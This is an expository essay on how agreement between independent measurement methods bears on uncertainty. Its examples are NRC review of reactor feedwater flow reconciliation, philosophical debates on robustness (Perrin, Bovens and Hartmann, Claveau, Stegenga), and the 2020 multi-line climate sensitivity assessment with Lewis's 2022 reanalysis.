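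The NRC still judged the safety significance low, and allowed plants already using CROSSFLOW to continue if they checked that their meters met the requirements. Its analyses of accidents at slightly higher power gave results only slightly worse than before and still within the safety criteria. Margins elsewhere in the analysis protected the plants, so these results are not evidence that the meters were as accurate as stated.

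### Recovering the margin by calculation

Data reconciliation could let a plant recover the margin without buying a new flow meter. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, submitted such a method to the NRC in January 2021. The method combines the feedwater reading with up to hundreds of other plant measurements, using conservation laws and other known relations between them. It could also provide a backup when an ultrasonic meter fails.

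The NRC accepted the method in August 2023, with eleven conditions. James (2023) told EPRI in *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337* that the acceptance covers only the general method. A plant that wants a higher limit must still apply separately and show that it meets the conditions.

The NRC's evaluation states that it is "mathematically guaranteed" that the reconciled uncertainty will not exceed that of the individual measurements. Its appendix includes a simple case for testing this claim. Two meters in the same pipe read 245 ± 12.25 and 250 ± 12.5 kg/s (95% intervals). The only constraint is that both flows are equal, so reconciliation gives the inverse-variance weighted average, 247.45 ± 8.75 kg/s, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

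The table keeps those weights and changes one assumption at a time. In every row, the method still reports an interval of ±8.75 kg/s.

| What is actually true | Actual 95% interval (kg/s) |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions are right | ±8.75 |
| The two errors have a correlation of 0.5 | ±10.7 |
| The two errors have a correlation of 1 | ±12.4, slightly wider than the first meter's |
| The first meter's interval should be ±50 | ±26.2, twice as wide as the second meter's |
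| A leak between the meters removes 10 kg/s | ±8.75, but centred 4.9 too low for the flow before the leak |

The guarantee therefore applies to the calculated uncertainty, and to the actual uncertainty only if the stated errors, their correlations and the constraints are correct.

The method also relies heavily on instruments other than the flow meter. Suppose a venturi has a 95% interval of ±2% and reconciliation reduces it to ±0.6%. If the errors are uncorrelated, the rest of the plant's instruments must together measure the feedwater flow to within ±0.63%, and they receive 91% of the weight in the combined estimate. The NRC warns that engineers may never have analysed many of these instruments as carefully as those in the traditional heat balance.

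### What happens if the method is wrong

NRC staff considered what would happen if the method gave too small an uncertainty, too low a flow, or both. An error in the opposite direction would make the plant run at lower power, so they did not count it as a danger.

To limit the error in the flow, they relied on a check in EPRI's method called the penalty. It requires

(x_M − x_R)² / max(σ_M² − σ_R², σ_M²/10) ≤ 1

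Here x_M is the measured flow, x_R is the reconciled flow, and σ_M and σ_R are their standard uncertainties. If all the assumptions are right, σ_M² − σ_R² is the variance of the difference between the two flows. The second term in the denominator stops the limit from becoming too tight when reconciliation hardly changes the uncertainty.

With 95% intervals of 2% and 0.6%, σ_M is 1.02% and σ_R is 0.31%. The reconciled flow can then be at most √(1.02² − 0.31²), or 0.97%, below the measured flow. The check as the NRC writes it is strict, because a sound model with normal errors would fail it about once in three independent trials.

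The staff assumed that power would be wrong by the same percentage as the flow, an assumption they considered slightly cautious. This gave the following worst cases.

| What goes wrong | Assumptions | Power above the safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The uncertainty is too small | The plant believes it is 0, but it is 2% | 2% |
| The flow is too low | The flow is 0.97% low, with another 0.6% for its uncertainty | 1.6% |
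| Both | The flow is 1.02% low, and the plant believes an uncertainty of 2% is 0 | 3% |

The penalty compares the reconciled flow with the measured flow, but the danger depends on how far the reconciled flow is from the true flow. If the reconciled and measured flows are both 2% too low, the penalty is zero. This weakness affects the last two rows. The staff recognised that they were using the measured flow in place of the true one, and multiplied the 3% by a safety factor of 1.5, chosen by engineering judgement, to get 4.5%.

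According to the staff, running 4.5% above the analysed power would not directly make the fuel fail, but an accident starting from that power would be outside the safety analysis. They thought such a large error very unlikely but could not calculate its probability. They ruled out a high risk but lacked the evidence to choose between medium and low, so they made their acceptance conditional.

### The eleven conditions

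Each condition addresses an assumption in the method or a way of checking its results.

| | The plant should show that | The staff's comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The uncertainties include errors from the whole path between sensor and stored reading | Concentrate on instruments that contribute at least 0.5% of the uncertainty |
| 2 | It is reasonable to treat the measurements as normally distributed | Statistical tests would produce too many false alarms |
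| 3 | The measurement errors are independent | Shared makers, software or calculations can link them |
| 4 | Every constraint is correct | The plant is unlikely to be able to prove this for each one |
| 5 | The plant was running steadily during the measurements | Concentrate on the most important instruments |
| 6 | The set of constraints is appropriate | The plant must not choose constraints because it likes the answer |
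| 7 | The constraints are linear, or nearly so, around the operating point | The uncertainty calculation assumes this |
| 8 | Normal variation in the readings barely changes the result | The plant can test this by simulation |
| 9 | The reconciled flow is more accurate than the measured one, and its uncertainty is accurate or cautious | This needs validation data |
| 10 | Each average uses the same number of readings, or the calculation allows for the difference | The conversion between types of standard deviation depends on it |
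| 11 | The reconciled flow stays within a reasonable distance of the measured flow | The penalty is one acceptable check |

The third condition is hard to meet because instruments that share a manufacturer or software can develop the same fault. At Byron and Braidwood, similar signal faults affected meters of one make at three reactors. The staff generally expect different instruments to have independent errors, and say that a shared manufacturer or shared software would matter only if something went wrong with it.

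The first condition allows less effort on minor instruments, because analysing hundreds of them in full would make the method impractical. But their errors can add up. If 100 instruments each contribute 0.4% of the uncertainty, all fall below the 0.5% threshold but together contribute 40%.

The sixth condition guards against the financial incentive to underestimate the flow, since a lower estimate lets the plant produce more power. EPRI's report also describes a tuning process in which engineers look for systematic errors by comparing results with expectations. The staff accepted that this might reveal an error but doubted that it could show how large the error was. They wanted engineers to model the important instruments directly.

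For several of the other conditions, the staff did not expect complete proof and relied on the ninth condition. The strongest validation would be at a plant with an accurate ultrasonic meter whose readings the model does not use, even indirectly through corrections to the venturi. The staff asked for "significant overlap" between the intervals for the reconciled flow and the ultrasonic meter, but did not define it. A plant could instead check whether the difference between the two measurements falls outside its expected 95% range. If each interval is ±0.6%, that range is ±0.85%, and the test would detect a 1% error in the reconciled flow about 64% of the time.

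Engineers at a plant without such a meter would first validate the method at a similar plant that has one. They would then remove the venturi reading from their own plant's model, predict the flow from the other instruments, and compare the prediction with the venturi. With intervals of ±0.63% for the prediction and ±2% for the venturi, the expected range for the difference is ±2.1%, so this comparison would detect a 1% error only about 15% of the time. Repeating it every day would help little if most of the venturi's error is systematic. The comparison can expose a large fault, but evidence for an accuracy of 0.6% has to come from the similar plant. The engineers must then justify applying that plant's results to different pipework and instruments, much as CROSSFLOW's users had to justify applying a laboratory calibration in a plant.

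## Why unlike methods might count for more than repeats

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. The copies would all agree even if the reporter had made a mistake. A different newspaper would be a better check, unless both papers had copied the story from the same news agency.

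Engineers at a power plant can list the errors in two flow meters and estimate how far the meters share them. In much of science nobody can do this, because the methods are too new or because what they are meant to detect may not exist. Philosophers have therefore asked whether agreement between unlike methods is evidence in its own right. They call a result robust if several different methods produce it, and call the search for such agreement robustness analysis or triangulation.

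### The argument from agreement

The usual argument has three premises:

1. The methods work in different ways, so they would probably go wrong in different ways.
2. They give the same result.
3. If the result were an artefact, created by the methods rather than by the thing they study, this agreement would be improbable.

The conclusion is that the result is probably not an artefact.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, gave an influential version of this argument in 1981. He wanted scientists to look for results that hold across at least partly independent methods, and to explain any disagreement. Schupbach sets out Wimsatt's calculation in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each of n methods misleads with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them mislead with probability pⁿ. For three methods with p = 10%, this is 0.1%, but for three copies of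 one newspaper it is still 10%, because they all contain the same errors.

That figure is the chance of three failures before anyone has seen the results. The chance that an agreed result is wrong also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose each of three methods answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and all three answer yes. If the hypothesis started with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that it is false falls to 0.14%. If it started with a 1% chance, the chance that it is false is still 12%, because three wrong answers have a probability of 0.99 × 0.1³ = 0.00099 and three right ones 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.00729. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) mentions this objection without taking a side.

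He puts more weight on cases where unlike methods agreed on something false. Biologists who prepared bacteria for the electron microscope in several different ways saw a bag-shaped structure, which they named the mesosome. Biologists now think the preparation created it. Nicolas Rasmussen used this history to argue against relying on robustness. Sylvia Culp replied that robustness had exposed the mistake, because further experiments showed that mesosomes appeared with only some preparation methods.

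### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The best-known example of the argument is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules, which some leading scientists still doubted around 1900. Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen gas. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* counts thirteen ways of determining N in Perrin's work, three of them from his own experiments. The table gives the values he listed in his book *Les Atomes* (1913).

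| Phenomenon | What the method used | N (×10²³) |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Viscosity | 6.2 |
| Brownian motion | Height distribution of grains (Perrin) | 6.83 |
| | Displacement of grains (Perrin) | 6.88 |
| | Rotation of grains (Perrin) | 6.5 |
| | Diffusion of grains | 6.9 |
| Scattered light | Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| | Blue of the sky | 6.0 |
| Heat radiation | Spectrum of a black body | 6.4 |
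| Electricity | Charged spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity | Charge of the emitted particles | 6.25 |
| | Helium produced | 6.4 |
| | Radium lost | 7.1 |
| | Energy radiated | 6.0 |

For the first of his own methods, Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. Gravity pulls the grains down and collisions with molecules keep them spread out, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does. If there are n₁ grains at one level and n₂ at a level h higher, then

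ln(n₁/n₂) = Nv(D − d)gh/RT

where v is the volume of a grain, D and d are the densities of the grain and the water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. The other two methods used the irregular movement of single grains, known as Brownian motion. In a time t, a grain of radius b moves along any one direction by a mean square distance of RTt/(3πηbN) and turns about any one axis by a mean square angle of RTt/(4πηb³N), where η is the viscosity of the water.

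These three methods use different observations, but all need the gas constant, the temperature and the radius of the grains. If a mistake made every radius 1% too large, the height and rotation methods would give values of N about 3% too low, and the displacement method would give a value about 1% too low.

Errors of this size need not undermine the argument for molecules. If molecules did not exist, the way resin settles in water would have no connection with the amount of helium that radium gives off, and the thirteen formulae should give unrelated numbers. Suppose each formula could have given any value across a thousandfold range, with the chances spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The highest value in the table is 1.25 times the lowest. The chance that two more methods would both land within a factor of 1.25 of the first is about 0.4%. Three methods without a common source of error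 would therefore be enough to make coincidence a poor explanation. Stegenga, who is critical of robustness in general, accepts that Perrin's argument was convincing.

### When repeats confirm more than variety

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found cases where a reading from a second, independent instrument is no more persuasive than a second reading from the first. An instrument in their model is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the hypothesis is true. The table shows the probability of two positive reports in the simplest form of the model, where the instruments test the hypothesis directly.

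| | If the hypothesis is true | If the hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument used twice | r + (1 − r)a² | (1 − r)a² |
| Two independent instruments | [r + (1 − r)a]² | [(1 − r)a]² |

Suppose r and a are both 0.2, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. For one instrument used twice, the two entries are 0.232 and 0.032, so the probability rises to 0.232/(0.232 + 0.032), or 88%. For two instruments, the entries are 0.1296 and 0.0256, and the probability rises to only 84%.

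The repeat does better because it also tests the instrument. A randomiser with a = 0.2 gives two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so the second positive raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 38% to 76%. With two separate instruments, the probability that at least one is reliable reaches only 67%.

One instrument gives more support than two whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than ½. This can happen only if each instrument is more likely to be a randomiser than to be reliable. The full model adds a step, because scientists usually test a consequence that the hypothesis makes likely but not certain. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, with the same r and a, the probabilities are 80% for one instrument and 77% for two.

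The added step also means that a second positive report can make the hypothesis less probable. Suppose one instrument tests two different consequences, each with a 30% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, and r and a are both 0.5. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 59%, but the second lowers it to 57%. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences occur only 9% of the time, while a randomiser reports both 25% of the time. Two positive reports therefore suggest that the instrument is a randomiser.

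Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty instruments in science rarely behave like this. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer, even if the data are misleading. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy recorded neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment would not have persuaded physicists, because they suspected a constant bias. They wanted results from a different detector, such as ICARUS, which was only partly independent because it used the same neutrino beam. The cause was a defect in OPERA's equipment.

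Claveau keeps the rest of the model but replaces the randomiser with a biased source that always gives the same report. With probability a, every report is positive; otherwise, every report is negative. Because its reports never conflict, repeating the test reveals nothing. The table compares the two models, again with r and a at 0.2 and a starting probability of 50%.

| What a faulty instrument does | After one positive report | After a second from the same instrument | After a second from an independent instrument |
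|---|---|---|---|
| Gives random reports | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| Always gives the same report | 69% | 69% | 84% |

The second row is Wittgenstein's newspaper, where another copy adds nothing.

Real methods usually share some faults but not others, so Claveau also studied degrees of independence. He found that a little more independence can sometimes reduce the support for a hypothesis, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. The reduction can be very small. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of being reliable, and 90% of unreliable sources are biased towards a positive report. Two positive reports raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 51.4% if the sources share every fault, 51.2% if they are slightly independent, and 52.8% if they are fully independent.

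Even this exception may depend on how one measures partial independence. Landes (2020) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure is inconsistent and that the exceptions disappear under a more natural one. Claveau and Grenier, however, found further exceptions and now regard the preference for varied evidence as a rule of thumb.

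*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both original models are limited because they treat a faulty instrument's report as carrying no information. A faulty gauge that reads two bar low still follows the pressure, and anyone who learns the offset can correct it. Claveau deliberately left out such calibration errors. His results therefore help show when a second method makes a claim more credible, but they give no rule for the width of a bound.

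### Different in the way that matters

Schupbach thinks philosophers have looked for the wrong kind of difference between methods. His main example is the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He first suspected the cause was peculiar to that pollen, but the pollen of other plants moved too. To test whether the cause was a force found only in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion.

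These experiments were far from independent. They used much the same equipment, liquid and lighting, so a fault in one would probably have affected the others. Perrin nevertheless cited them as strong evidence that the motion comes from the liquid itself. Schupbach argues that each new experiment could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. On his account, a new method is relevantly different if the favoured hypothesis would explain why the method detects the effect, and a rival not yet ruled out would explain why it doesn't.

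Suppose an observer thinks that a vital force and movements in the water are equally probable explanations for the motion of pollen in water. Pollen from one more plant would move in either case, so seeing it move leaves the probabilities at 50% each. Powdered stone might appear to move 95% of the time if the water is responsible, and 5% of the time, through mistakes in observation, if a vital force is. Seeing the stone move raises the probability of the water explanation to 95%. A small change to the experiment can therefore shift the probabilities more than a large change that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations.

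This helps a reader choose a second newspaper. A reader who worries that the first paper's reporter misheard a witness needs a paper whose reporter spoke to someone else, even if both papers use the same printer. The weakness is that someone has to think of a rival explanation before it can be tested. A long series of experiments can eliminate every proposed rival and leave the true explanation untested because nobody has thought of it.

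### When unlike methods disagree, or one is better

Stegenga's main objection is that unlike methods usually disagree. Sometimes their results contradict each other, and sometimes they are so different in kind that comparing them requires doubtful assumptions. His example is a dispute, unresolved when he wrote, about how influenza spreads. Clinicians thought it spread by close contact, because outbreaks did not disperse over long distances and staff rarely caught it unless they cared closely for a patient. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models of sneezes and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft. Animal studies gave mixed results.

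Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones that filter the air. A British guideline of 2007 cited the "balance of evidence" in favour of transmission by contact and large droplets, but did not explain how that evidence had been weighed. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence creates the problem.

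*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that robustness is still a valuable aim of research. The neutron lifetime is a good example, since the conflict between bottle and beam experiments led physicists to design new experiments with different sources of error. Stegenga's complaint that scientists lack systematic ways to combine discordant evidence is also too broad for measurements of a single quantity. Dark uncertainty and covariance union both do this systematically, although each depends on assumptions about which errors are possible. His complaint is much stronger for influenza, where there was no agreed way to compare a doctor's experience with a model of droplets. An authority that could not wait for an answer could still have chosen masks that work in either case and accepted their drawbacks.

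The philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that agreement between methods plays much part in science. According to Stegenga's review of *Seeing Things* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hudson argues that scientists mostly rely on their single most reliable method. They may use independent evidence to decide which of several methods to trust, but Hudson distinguishes this from counting agreement as support. He finds the idea of independence unclear and denies that Perrin's reasoning depended on convergence.

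Stegenga answers that ignoring less reliable evidence can be a serious mistake. For example, if one small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, but ten large studies of a less trusted type find that it increases the risk by 1%, a doctor should not disregard the ten studies.

He also rejects Hudson's claim that if two witnesses are independent once the truth is known, then so are two identical reports from one witness. Even someone who already knows whether a newspaper story is true can learn from one copy of the paper exactly what a second copy will contain, but not what an independent newspaper will contain.

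Hudson's advice to use only the better of two meters is right when their errors are correlated so that the worse one adds nothing, but it loses some precision when the errors are uncorrelated. Reactor operators recovered most of their margin by installing one better instrument, as Hudson would expect. At Byron, however, comparing several meters helped expose the faulty ones.

### Whether an effect is real, and how large it is

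Agreement between methods can support the conclusion that something exists as well as a conclusion about its value, and Perrin's values of Avogadro's number, N, support the two to different degrees. Concluding that molecules exist required only the judgement that thirteen unrelated formulae would be very unlikely to give such similar numbers by chance. A shared error of 10% would hardly have weakened that conclusion, because the dispute was over whether N counted anything real rather than over its value.

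The other possible conclusion is that N lies within a narrow range. The thirteen values average 6.60, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If their errors were independent and centred on zero, the average would have a standard uncertainty of 0.45/√13, or 0.12, and a 95% interval of about 6.3 to 6.9. The modern value is 6.022, so eleven of the thirteen values were too high, and the average was wrong by more than four times its calculated uncertainty. Relying on the height experiment alone would have been worse, since its value was 13% too high.

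A realistic interval would have had to include an estimate of the errors the methods shared. Adding a shared standard uncertainty of 5%, for example, widens the interval to about 5.9 to 7.3, which contains the modern value. But that 5% cannot be estimated from the thirteen values, because an error that raises them all by the same proportion does not change how well they agree. Someone would have had to examine the inputs, such as the radius of the grains, and work out how each one affected each method.

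Schupbach's test does not remove this need, because a method can rule out every known rival explanation and still share a calibration error with the other methods. If two gauges of different makes agree, there is little doubt that a vessel is under pressure, but the upper bound on that pressure still depends on whether their calibration laboratories used the same reference standard.

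## Climate sensitivity: three lines of evidence

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the atmosphere doubles. Nobody can measure it directly, because CO₂ has not yet doubled and the oceans would take centuries to finish warming. Climate scientists instead infer it from several different kinds of evidence, as Perrin did with Avogadro's number. They have also tried to work out which errors these kinds of evidence share and how much those errors should widen the uncertainty range.

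In 1979 a committee led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 K (a difference of one kelvin, K, equals one degree Celsius), without attaching a probability to this range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013 and judged it at least 66% likely to contain the true value. From one generation of climate models to the next, the range of their sensitivities widened from 2.1–4.7 K to 1.8–5.6 K.

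In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues (2020) combined evidence from the processes that amplify or dampen warming, the record of warming since the nineteenth century, and much older climates. They narrowed the range for climate sensitivity to 2.6–3.9 K at 66% probability.

### From heat to temperature

Doubling CO₂ initially reduces the heat that the Earth loses to space by F, which is about 4.0 watts per square metre (W/m²), with a standard uncertainty of 0.3. The planet then warms until it is losing that much more heat. The feedback parameter, λ, is the change in the net heat reaching the planet for each kelvin of warming. It is negative in a stable climate, because a warmer planet radiates more. Warming stops when F + λS = 0, so the sensitivity is

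S = −F/λ

If λ is −1.30 W/m² per kelvin, S is 4.0/1.30, or 3.1 K. If λ has a standard uncertainty of 0.44, shifting it by that amount gives a sensitivity of 2.3 K in one direction and 4.7 K in the other. The same error in λ therefore raises S by 1.6 K or lowers it by only 0.8 K, which makes a high sensitivity harder to rule out than a low one.

Sherwood and colleagues define S from the warming in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of CO₂. They extrapolate that warming to the point where the planet stops gaining heat, then halve it to represent one doubling. In long model simulations, the true equilibrium sensitivity averages 6% higher than S. They give the ratio of equilibrium sensitivity to S an uncertainty of 20%.

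### What each line of evidence measures

The process estimate of λ is the sum of six feedbacks. The largest is the extra radiation a warmer planet emits. Others include the increase in water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, the melting of reflective snow and ice, and changes in clouds, which are the least certain. Scientists estimate these feedbacks from satellite observations, basic physics and detailed simulations. The errors in the six feedbacks are assumed to be normal and independent, so their variances add, giving λ = −1.30 ± 0.44.

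The historical evidence comes from comparing observed warming with the forcing that caused it, which is the change in the planet's heat balance from outside influences such as greenhouse gases. Since the late nineteenth century, the world has warmed by 1.03 K under a net forcing of about 1.83 W/m², and it now absorbs about 0.6 W/m² more heat than it did then. These central values give λ = −(1.83 − 0.6)/1.03 = −1.19, and a sensitivity of about 3.4 K.

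The main error comes from aerosols, airborne particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. They have offset an unknown part of the warming from greenhouse gases, so the 90% range for the net forcing runs from about zero to 2.71 W/m². If the forcing was very small, even modest warming implies an extremely high sensitivity, so the historical record sets only a weak upper limit on sensitivity. The lower limit is firmer because even a forcing of 2.71 W/m² gives a sensitivity of about 2 K.

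The oceans have also warmed unevenly. Climate models indicate that the pattern so far has made the planet lose more heat per kelvin than it will in the long run. Sherwood and colleagues correct λ for this "pattern effect" by 0.5 ± 0.3, which changes the central value to −0.69 and the sensitivity to 5.8 K. But the full historical likelihood peaks much closer to the estimates from the other two lines of evidence, because the uncertainty about aerosols is lopsided.

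Paleoclimate evidence indicates that at the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was about 5 ± 1 K colder than just before industrialisation. Lower greenhouse gases, larger ice sheets, sparser vegetation and dustier air together produced a forcing of about −8.43 W/m². Scaling the temperature change to the 4.0 W/m² forcing from doubled CO₂ gives a warming of 5 × 4.0/8.43, or 2.4 K. After corrections for differences between a glacial climate and today's, the likelihood peaks at 2.5 K.

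The size of the ice-age forcing is a major source of error. Combining the uncertainties of the individual influences by root-sum-square gives a total of ±1.4 W/m², but Sherwood and colleagues used ±2 because the influences may interact and published estimates differ.

The other ancient climate is the mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, when the world was about 3 ± 1 K warmer than before industrialisation. The main uncertainties are the amount of CO₂ and how much warming came from smaller ice sheets and changed vegetation. The likelihood for climate sensitivity from this period peaks at 3.2 K.

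### Multiplying the evidence

If the lines are independent, Bayes' theorem combines them approximately as

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | process evidence) × p(historical record | λ) × p(paleoclimate record | λ)

The first term already includes a prior on the feedbacks, so the prior is counted only once. Converting λ to S gives the probability distribution for climate sensitivity.

The two ancient climates together limit sensitivity more tightly than either does alone. At a sensitivity of 6 K, the ice-age likelihood is about a third of its peak value and the mid-Pliocene likelihood is about 40% of its peak. Neither alone would rule out 6 K, but their product is only about 0.14. Multiplying them is reasonable because their main errors differ. For example, scientists can measure ice-age CO₂ directly in air trapped in ice cores, but they have to infer mid-Pliocene CO₂ from chemical traces. The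 highly uncertain forcing from large ice sheets affects only the ice-age estimate.

The table gives the main result, which Sherwood and colleagues call their baseline, and what happens when they change one part of the calculation.

| Calculation | 66% range (K) | 90% range (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the mid-Pliocene | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
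| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any paleoclimate evidence | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| With more extreme errors allowed | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |
| With a uniform prior on S | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" treats four changes to its analysis as the limits of what is plausible: using a uniform prior on climate sensitivity (S), or leaving out the historical record, the mid-Pliocene or the ice age. Under these four tests, the 66% range for S stays within 2.3–4.5 K and the 90% range within 2.0–5.7 K. The paper advises more caution about the 90% ranges, which depend on the tails of the distributions.

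### Why the low end moved and the high end barely did

Almost all the narrowing that holds across these tests is at the low end of the old 1.5–4.5 K range. The lower end rises to at least 2.3 K in every test. The upper end falls to 3.9 K in the baseline but remains at 4.5 K with the uniform prior on S.

All three lines count against a sensitivity below 2 K, so removing any one of them still leaves the 5th percentile at 2.0 K or higher. The historical record matters most here. Sherwood and colleagues also work out that, for a sensitivity of 1 K, the ice age could have been only about 3 K colder, at the very edge of the evidence, and the ice sheets would have needed a forcing of around −8 W/m². Most estimates of that forcing are between −2 and −4 W/m².

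The case against values above 4.5 K depends more on the ice age. A sensitivity of 6 K would require an ice-age cooling of about 7 K, and the ice sheets, dust and other influences apart from CO₂ would need to have had less than half their estimated effect. That is unlikely, but less so than what a sensitivity of 1 K would require. Without any paleoclimate evidence, the 95th percentile rises from 4.7 to 6.4 K, which is above the paper's limit of 5.7 K. None of the paper's four tests removed both ancient climates together, so someone who distrusts all paleoclimate evidence would need a higher upper bound than the paper gives.

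### Looking for shared errors

Sherwood and colleagues listed errors that might affect more than one line of evidence and asked which way each would push the results. Errors that push two lines in opposite directions partly cancel, so ignoring the link between those lines is cautious. The team therefore concentrated on errors that would push two lines the same way.

All three lines of evidence depend on the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. If it is higher than expected, the estimates of S from the process and paleoclimate evidence should rise, while the estimate from the historical record should fall. The calculation treats this forcing as a single unknown throughout, so it carries the forcing's error through all three lines together. JCGM recommends the same treatment for an input that several measurements share.

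Errors about aerosols should also tend to cancel. If today's aerosols cool the planet less than expected, the net forcing has been larger than assumed, so the sensitivity estimated from the historical record is too high. Overestimating the cooling from ice-age dust would make the paleoclimate estimate too low. Because the aerosols differ and their effects are complex, the analysis also included extreme cases in which the errors were completely linked or completely opposed. The final distribution changed only modestly.

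Climate models are a more obvious common cause, because all three lines use them. Modellers know how much the world has warmed, and may have chosen aerosol effects that reproduce that warming or discarded models whose sensitivities were out of favour. To limit this problem, Sherwood and colleagues did not use the models' sensitivities as evidence. They checked the main feedbacks against observations, and took the historical aerosol forcing from estimates that don't rely on past temperatures.

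The assessment did find one error that could bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. The process and historical evidence both assume that long-term warming will be fairly uniform across the tropics, as models predict. If CO₂ causes the uneven warming seen so far, both lines give too high a sensitivity. To test the effect, the assessment approximated the two lines as λ = −1.30 ± 0.44 and λ = −1.07 ± 0.55, and assumed a shared error of ±0.21. The correlation between them is then 0.21²/(0.44 × 0.55), or about 0.18.

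With these two lines alone, including the shared error widened the 90% range for S from 2.2–6.9 K to 2.1–7.4 K. The effect is small because most of the error in each line is separate. But the size of the shared error depends on the assumption that half the variance in the pattern effect came from the uncertain warming pattern. A larger share would have widened the range more.

They dealt with other dependence by leaving evidence out. A sudden warming about 56 million years ago also gives information about sensitivity, but its temperature and CO₂ estimates rely on much the same methods as those for the mid-Pliocene. With an assumed 80% correlation between the errors, adding this event narrowed the upper tail only slightly, so they excluded it from the main result. They also excluded relationships found across climate models between S and features of today's climate, partly because these might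 not be independent of the other evidence.

None of this accounts for errors nobody has thought of. The assessment argues that only clouds could produce a large unexpected feedback, and that such a feedback should have shown up in past temperatures unless another unexpected, unrelated effect cancelled it. It also treats recalculating the result without one line of evidence as a generous allowance for dependence between any two lines. This works if the remaining lines have realistic uncertainties, but it cannot protect against a mistake that affects all three.

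### The choice of prior

The prior still matters because the evidence does not constrain high sensitivities tightly enough. The baseline assigns equal prior probability to every value of each feedback, and therefore to every value of λ. Because S = −F/λ, high values of S start with less probability. With F at 4.0 W/m², a sensitivity of 3–4 K corresponds to a range of λ 3.5 times as wide as a sensitivity of 6–7 K, so it starts out 3.5 times as probable.

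The alternative is a prior that makes every value of S from near zero to 20 K equally likely. This prior favours high values of S, even though it sounds more neutral. A high S requires the feedbacks to add up to almost zero, so the prior implies that they tend to offset one another. In the version that Sherwood and colleagues used, each feedback had a prior correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the other five. They saw no physical reason to assume this, but kept the prior as a test.

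It raises the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 5.7 K. Leaving out the process evidence as well raises it to 6.9 K. An upper bound on climate sensitivity therefore depends partly on an assumption that the measurements cannot settle.

### Lewis's reanalysis

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher in Britain, reanalyzed the same lines of evidence as the 2020 assessment in 2022 and found a much lower sensitivity. He objected first to the statistics, arguing that an analyst should calculate the prior mathematically from how the data were obtained, so that a stated 95% bound has close to 95% coverage. He also reported that the assessment had used an unsound method to calculate some of its likelihoods, which made high sensitivities look less likely than they should.

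These corrections raise the upper bound. With the original inputs, his method gives a median of 3.2 K and a 95th percentile of 5.05 K, compared with 3.1 and 4.7 K in the baseline. Changing the inputs accounts for all of the reduction in his revised estimate, which has a median of 2.16 K, a 66% range of 1.75–2.7 K and a 90% range of 1.55–3.2 K.

One change is a lower CO₂ forcing. In most climate models, feedbacks weaken during the 150 years used to define S, so a straight line fitted to those years and extended back to the start gives a forcing about 14% below the real one. Lewis argued that the definition of S requires the lower figure, which on its own reduces the central process estimate from 3.1 to about 2.6 K. This and related changes to CO₂, together with the IPCC's newer figures for historical forcing and temperature, lower the combined median by almost 0.6 K. More recent evidence on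 the pattern effect and the mid-Pliocene lowers it by another 0.25 K. Weaker cloud feedback and revised ice-age figures account for most of the rest.

Lewis sorted his revisions into six groups. Five lowered the median and the sixth, on aerosols, left it about the same. The revisions may all be right, but one person chose them, so any bias in his judgement could affect all three lines at once. Views shared among the 2020 assessment's 25 authors could have done the same. Neither calculation includes this kind of dependence, and the two 66% ranges barely overlap.

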